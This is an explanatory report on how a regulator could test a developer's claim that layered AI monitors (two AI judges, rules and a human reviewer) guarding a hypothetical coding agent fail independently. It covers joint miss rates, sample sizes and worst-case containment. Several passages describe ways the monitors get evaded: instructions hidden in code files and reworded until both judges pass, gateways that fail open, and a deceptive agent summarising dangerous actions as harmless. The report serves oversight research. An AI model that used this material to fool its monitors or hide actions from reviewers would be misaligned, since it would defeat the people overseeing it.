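A regulator can err by accepting a false claim of independence or by rejecting a useful safeguard because its independence is unproven. Yang's two AI judges illustrate both mistakes. Out of 10,000 dangerous actions like those in the test, one judge alone would miss about 1,050 and the pair would miss about 520. If the regulator assumed the judges were independent, it would expect only about 110 misses and might allow a use nearly five times as dangerous as it believed. If it rejected the second judge, about 530 more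 dangerous actions would get through.

The regulator can avoid much of this dilemma by deciding separately whether a developer may use a safeguard and how much credit the safeguard earns. A developer could install the second judge immediately, but claim credit only for the joint miss rate it had measured. The distinction matters because, in the American nuclear dispute, unclear rules about credit probably helped keep ageing equipment in service. A safeguard that blocks many harmless requests would still need a separate justification.

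When the evidence is uncertain, whether wrongly accepting a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting it depends on whether people can undo the damage. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether recovery would be possible. A company with backups can restore files that a coding agent deleted, so a regulator could accept some doubt about the agent's monitors. Nobody can withdraw instructions for a biological weapon once they have spread, so doubt should count heavily against the claim.

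### What to keep, replace and leave behind

Three nuclear practices carry over to AI unchanged. Regulators can presume that copies of one model fail together, require a search for shared resources and tools, and insist that an emergency stop bypass the system it stops. Analysis that assumes failure also carries over for agents with strict limits on what they can do.

Other practices need a substitute:

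| Nuclear practice | Substitute for AI |
|---|---|
| The plant needs approval before it operates | The developer gets no credit for independence without evidence, unless a law requires approval |
| Reviewers judge diversity mainly from the design | Developers test the safeguards together, including against skilled attackers |
| Analysts work through a fixed list of accidents | Analysts study representative uses and specified kinds of attacker |
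| Regulations limit the radiation dose | A public body sets a limit for each serious harm |
| The equipment's job determines the level of review | The consequences, autonomy and scale of each use determine it |
| Operators act after 30 minutes | Risky actions wait for approval, and automatic stops handle the rest |
| A design goes through one long review | Developers repeat the tests whenever a safeguard or model changes |

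Exhaustive testing does not carry over to the models themselves, although it can work for a small guard. Regulators should also drop the favourable assumptions about plant conditions wherever an attacker could influence events. Nor should they follow the nuclear practice of treating a backup as fully working once reviewers accept that it is diverse. Two AI safeguards can differ in many ways and still miss half of the same cases, so an AI regulator has to give partial credit based on how often they fail together.

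## How would a regulator test one AI developer's claim?

The developer and product in the following example are invented, but the miss rates of the automatic checks come from Yang's tests of safeguards for AI agents.

A developer sells a coding agent that maintains software for 200 business customers. The agent edits code, runs commands and manages the customers' databases. The developer tells a regulator that four independent checks examine every risky action, such as deleting a database or sending data to an outside address. Two AI judges each miss 10.5% of dangerous actions, a set of fixed rules misses 13.4%, and the developer estimates that its human reviewer misses 5%. It multiplies the four rates:

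0.105 × 0.105 × 0.134 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00007

That is about seven dangerous actions in 100,000, so the developer claims that fewer than one in 10,000 gets through.

### Step 1: Draw the system and list what its parts share

The regulator asks for a diagram of everything an action passes through, much as nuclear analysts divide a protection system into blocks. In the diagram, the agent proposes an action, and a gateway program sends the action's text to the rules and both judges. If any of them flags the action, it waits for the reviewer, and otherwise it runs.

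The diagram shows that the reviewer's 5% doesn't belong in the calculation. The human reviewer sees only actions that another check has flagged, so an action that gets past the rules and both judges never reaches the reviewer. Without the 5%, the product is about 150 dangerous actions in 100,000 instead of seven, which is already above the developer's limit of ten.

The regulator then lists what the checks have in common:

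| Shared item | What depends on it | How it could defeat several checks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The agent and both judges | None of them recognises a certain kind of danger |
| Written policy | The judges' instructions, the rules and the reviewer's handbook | The policy omits a hazard |
| Text of the action | The rules and both judges | An attacker words the action to get past all three |
| Gateway | Every check | The gateway lets actions run when a check does not answer |
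| Vendor | Both judges | One update changes both |

People tend to overlook how the gateway handles a missing answer because they focus on whether a judge answers correctly. When Yang ran the judges on another team's collection of risky code, a platform filter blocked all of one judge's responses on 40 pieces. If a gateway treats a missing answer as approval, a filter like this could remove a judge on some of the actions that most need checking. The regulator can test this by disconnecting each check in turn and seeing whether the gateway still lets actions run.

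### Step 2: Count related safeguards once

The developer adapted both judges from one base model, so the regulator counts them as a single safeguard until joint test results show otherwise. The developer gave the judges different instructions, but this is weak evidence of independence because changing the prompt did almost nothing to make AI-written programs fail independently.

The rules work differently, so the regulator counts them separately. But the developer can't yet multiply their miss rate by a judge's, because it hasn't shown that the rules and the judge fail independently. For now the regulator assumes only that the three checks together do no worse than the best one alone, which misses 10.5% of dangerous actions. This holds however much their failures overlap, because any one check can stop an action.

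The developer now has a reason to produce better evidence, because multiplying the miss rates of the rules and both judges gives a combined miss rate about 70 times lower than the regulator's. Only a joint test can show which is closer to the truth.

### Step 3: Ask for joint test results

In a joint test, every check examines the same dangerous actions, and the developer records each verdict. Suppose the developer tests 560 dangerous actions and gets the results that Yang got. Each judge misses 59, and both miss the same 29. Applied to 100,000 dangerous actions, the results are:

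| Checks | Dangerous actions that pass, if the checks are independent | Dangerous actions that pass, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | About 1,100 | About 5,200 |
| Two judges and the rules | About 150 | Between about 360 and 1,250 |

The last entry is a range because it comes from Yang's counts for other combinations of checks. Seven actions got past both the rules and one of these judges, so at most seven got past all three checks. Two actions got past the rules and all four judges in the study, so at least two got past these three checks. Even the lower end of the range is 36 times the developer's limit of one in 10,000.

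If nobody is on duty to stop the actions that a judge refers to a person, the number of actions that pass both judges rises from about 5,200 to 6,250.

The regulator also needs to know how the developer ran the test, because small differences can change the results:

- **Presentation.** The judges should see each action as they would in normal use. When Yang showed judges one action at a time instead of ten, about one verdict in ten changed.
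- **Clues.** The test must not give away the answer. On one set of cases, a judge from DeepSeek failed to stop seven dangerous actions when it saw only the actions, and none when it also saw a person's written description of each.
- **Labels.** Someone has to decide which actions are dangerous. If the developer uses a model from the judges' own family, the labels may be wrong in the same places as the judges.
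- **Disputed cases.** For one of Yang's sets, a human annotator disagreed with the original label on 31 of 224 cases, and the project discarded them. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes some of the cases that are hardest to judge.

A regulator may not find joint results in what developers publish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents about leading AI models. Only one result in them gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested. None of the documents reported how closely the outcomes of similar test cases were related, which affects how much a test can prove.

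### Step 4: Work out how much testing the claim needs

Suppose the developer improves its checks and returns with a test in which no dangerous action got past all of them. The regulator has to decide what joint miss rate this result supports.

Let *p* be the true joint miss rate and *n* the number of dangerous cases in the test. Each case has a probability of 1 − *p* of being stopped. If the cases are independent of each other, the probability that the checks stop all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The regulator looks for the value of *p* at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke:

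(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a test of *n* trials finds no misses, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, because any higher rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and reminded them that complications not yet seen may still happen.

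To support a claim of one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 dangerous cases without a joint miss, because 3/*n* must be no more than 0.0001. At 99% confidence it would need about 46,000, as for the EPR's protection system. Testing 560 cases without a joint miss supports a claim of only about one in 190.

Existing tests are much smaller. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 cases, and one of the best known has 520. A test of 520 cases would show no misses 59% of the time even if the true miss rate were one in 1,000, ten times the rate this developer claims.

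A small test is much better at refuting a strong claim than at confirming one. If the developer's joint miss rate really were one in 10,000, a test of 560 actions would produce two or more joint misses only about once in 660 attempts. The first joint test found at least two, which was enough to reject the claim. A regulator can save effort by asking for a few hundred joint cases first and requiring the 30,000 cases only from developers that pass.

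The number of test cases needed rises if the larger test finds any joint misses. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control systems that learn by trial and error, gives figures for a much weaker claim, a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. The tester needs 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. For a rate of at most one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the same kind of calculation gives about 30,000 cases with no joint misses, 47,000 with one or 63,000 with two.

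The developer also can't keep adding cases until the results look good, because each extra check gives it another chance to pass by luck. It can avoid this problem by fixing the number of cases in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes an alternative for a related question, how likely the next case is to reveal a failure that testers haven't seen. After each update to an upper limit on that probability, the tester stops if the limit is below a threshold. The method controls the chance of stopping too early, provided that the test cases are independent draws from one source.

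Test cases are often less independent than they look. A developer that needs 30,000 might write 1,200 scenarios and have a model produce 25 versions of each. If a check handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too. Kaur uses a standard correction, in which *m* is the number of versions per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results:

effective number of cases ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

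With 25 versions and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 cases provide only as much evidence as about 8,800 independent cases. If the test found no failures, it would support a failure rate of roughly one in 2,900.

The developer might save money by testing the judges only on actions that the rules miss. Since the rules miss 13.4%, about 4,000 such actions could replace 30,000 ordinary ones. But they have to be a fair sample of what the rules miss in real use. Actions that engineers write to get past the rules may be much easier or harder for the judges than the real ones.

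### Why a clean test doesn't cover attackers

The 30,000 cases support the claim only for dangerous actions like those in the test. Suppose one unusual way of disguising a command defeats every check but would appear in only one in a million test cases. A test of 30,000 will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. Kaur notes more generally that a test with no failures sets no limit on how often harm occurs in real use without some assumption linking the test cases to that use.

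An attacker can also learn from refusals. In this case, someone might hide instructions in a code file that the agent reads, see that a check blocked the resulting action, and reword the instructions. If each rewording had an independent 5.2% chance of passing both judges, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 41% of the time. The regulator can ask the developer to suspend a task after the first block, which would make repeated attempts slower and easier to notice.

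The usual way to study such attackers is to hire some, but the regulator can't count each of their attempts as a separate test. By Kaur's count, an expert who tries 100 wordings, choosing each based on how the last one did, has run one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start with a different person or random starting point.

How much a failed attack shows depends on how well the attackers can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the regulator initially thinks both kinds are equally likely and the team fails, the odds that the system is safe become 9 to 1. If the team would also break 85% of the safe ones, the same failure moves the odds only to 1.5 to 1.

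The regulator can estimate how often the team finds real weaknesses by giving it a copy of the system with a known weakness. A team that can't find a planted weakness provides little reassurance when it finds none in the real system. The team's performance on safe systems is harder to measure, because someone first has to establish that a system is safe.

For very rare harms, testing may never be enough. Testing a claimed rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent cases. Kaur argues that in such cases developers should stop building larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence. One option is to show that the harm would stay limited even if the checks failed.

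### Step 5: Assume that every AI check fails

The regulator now supposes that the agent does the most harmful thing it can, that both judges approve every action, and that the attacker has found commands that none of the rules match. The reviewer sees nothing because no check has flagged anything. The remaining safeguards are the agent's permissions, any limits on its speed, and the means of shutting it down.

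The agent has permission to delete customers' databases and needs two seconds for each, so it could delete all 200 in under seven minutes. A customer might complain after 20 minutes, and staff might need another five to cancel the agent's password, by which time every database would be gone.

If the database system has a rate limit of one deletion every ten minutes, the agent can make only three in those 25 minutes. If it starts at midnight and nobody notices until eight in the morning, it can make 49. An attacker can choose the hour, so the regulator has to use the night-time figure. It might therefore ask for a daily limit of three deletions, with a manager's approval required for any more.

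The limit works only if the agent can't change it. The regulator should check that the limit is part of the database system, not the agent's program, and that the agent's password doesn't give access to the settings. The backups also have to be out of the agent's reach. If they are, the customers lose some hours of work but can restore their data.

An agent could copy a customer's records to a stranger's server outside the company in a single action, and neither a rate limit nor a shutdown could bring them back. Only a permission can contain this harm, such as a network setting that lets the agent contact just a short list of approved addresses.

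Staff should also show that they can shut the agent down during a task without going through the gateway, and show what happens to the unfinished task.

The regulator needs to examine separately whether the human reviewer has enough time, enough information and a manageable workload. The reviewer has enough time here because flagged actions wait for an answer. The reviewer may lack information, though, if they read a summary that the agent wrote. A mistaken or deceptive agent could make the action look harmless, so the reviewer should see the exact command and what it would affect.

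The reviewer's workload depends mostly on false alarms. In Yang's test, one judge wrongly flagged 16 of 379 harmless actions and the other flagged 18, so between 18 and 34 of the actions (roughly 5% to 9%) were flagged by at least one judge. If the agent attempts 2,000 risky but harmless actions a day, the reviewer receives about 95 to 180 false alarms, plus any from the rules. At three minutes each, a reviewer can check 160 in an eight-hour shift.

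If a dangerous action turns up once a week, the reviewer will see between 670 and 1,250 harmless actions for each dangerous one. People in that position are likely to start approving actions out of habit. The developer's 5% estimate needs to be tested under these conditions, for instance by slipping known dangerous actions into the ordinary queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. The system would have to intercept these test actions before they could run.

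### Step 6: Decide, and name what reopens the decision

The regulator rejects the claim that four independent checks let through fewer than one dangerous action in 10,000. The reviewer is not a separate check for unflagged actions, the two judges often miss the same dangerous actions, and the measured joint miss rate is far too high. The agent may still be acceptable for some uses, depending on what would happen if the AI checks failed.

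| Use | Result if the AI checks fail | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a test copy of the code | Staff discard the copy | Accept |
| Deleting customers' databases | Three databases lost, and staff restore them from backups | Accept on condition that the daily limit, separate backups and shutdown work |
| Sending data to any outside address | Permanent loss of privacy | Refuse until a permission restricts the addresses or much stronger evidence supports the checks |

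Accepting the first use assumes the test copy contains no real customer data and is not connected to the live system. If it is connected, the use belongs in a stricter category.

The regulator should state in the decision which changes would require a new review:

- The developer or its vendor changes the agent's model, either judge or the way the judges receive actions.
- Someone edits the rules, the written policy or the gateway's settings.
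- The agent gains a permission or starts a new kind of work.
- An action in real use gets past every check, or someone finds a new method of attack.
- The number of actions grows, or the developer reduces the reviewers' hours.

A new model version is the clearest reason to re-examine the claim, since miss rates in Yang's tests differed widely between two versions of one judge. A change in how a judge receives its cases may also matter. In two collections recorded under the same version, Claude Opus 4.8, the judge missed 48 and 72 of the 560 dangerous actions. Yang delivered the cases differently for each collection, but incomplete records for the first make it hard to confirm that this caused the difference.

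The NRC similarly tells nuclear reviewers to consider whether a modification could reduce the redundancy, diversity, separation or independence described in the plant's safety report. For the coding agent, the developer should record which model version produced each verdict, because a vendor may change the model without notice. Until the developer has tested a new version, it can keep using the old one or limit the agent to uses that don't rely on the judges.

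### How published proposals compare

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, documents evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute recommends that outside parties gather or assess some of the evidence.

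Most of the review of the coding agent would fit within those steps. The main difference is that the institute accepts evidence from attacks on either all the safeguards combined or individual components, whereas a claim of independence needs results for the combination. The five steps, as the institute summarises them, also don't require a list of what the safeguards share, but a developer could add one to its description of the safeguards without changing the rest of the process.

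*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies similar principles to an imaginary AI assistant. It measures how much time attackers need instead of how many cases get through. Red-team members try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each person gets for the hours spent. A mathematical model then estimates how many people without much expertise would persist for that long, and how much the assistant would increase the risk of serious harm. This method suits an adaptive attacker much better than a fixed list of cases does.

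The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that testing all the safeguards together can be impractical. If the system kept banning the red team's accounts, for example, the team would have less time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open in the main test and tell the red team when it would have lost one. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the red team's totals.

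This is a sensible way to combine separate tests, but it assumes that an attacker can't avoid one safeguard while working on the other. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours to find a working method and would lose five accounts along the way, each taking six hours to replace. The total is 70 hours. If the attacker can practise on another service that uses the same base model but never bans anyone, the total may be little more than 40. A regulator can raise this objection where the safety case requires the developer to show that its separate evaluations are conservative.

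The example also includes a version of the fifth step. The developer has to estimate how much risk would arise over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and then be able to bring the risk back down within a set time. Clymer and colleagues use a month as a placeholder for that time. A month may be reasonable for a slow route to harm, but the coding agent could delete every database in minutes, so the limits on it have to work automatically.

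### Who could do the review

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a regulator or the company's board decides. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. For the coding agent, the developer is best placed to draw the diagram and run the large joint test, because it has the system and pays for the computing. An outside evaluator could write a smaller set of hidden cases, watch the shutdown and organise the attacks.

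The evaluator should repeat parts of the developer's test and also examine its design. Kaur considers examining the design the distinctive job of an independent evaluator, because someone without a stake in the release needs to judge whether a test is large and realistic enough for the claim. Kaur also recommends that independent bodies control access to test cases so that developers can't tune their systems to them.

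A government institute could do much of this work. The AI Security Institute regards repeat evaluations as essential for tracking safeguards over time. But techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, reported that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". Someone else would have to decide whether the coding agent may delete databases. If a company board makes that decision, it should at least receive the findings directly from the evaluator, rather than a summary by the developer's staff.

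The reviewer will probably use AI to help read the code and sort through thousands of verdicts. They should choose a model unrelated to the agent and its judges, and have people check a sample of what it passes as harmless, because even an unrelated model may miss some of the dangers the judges miss.
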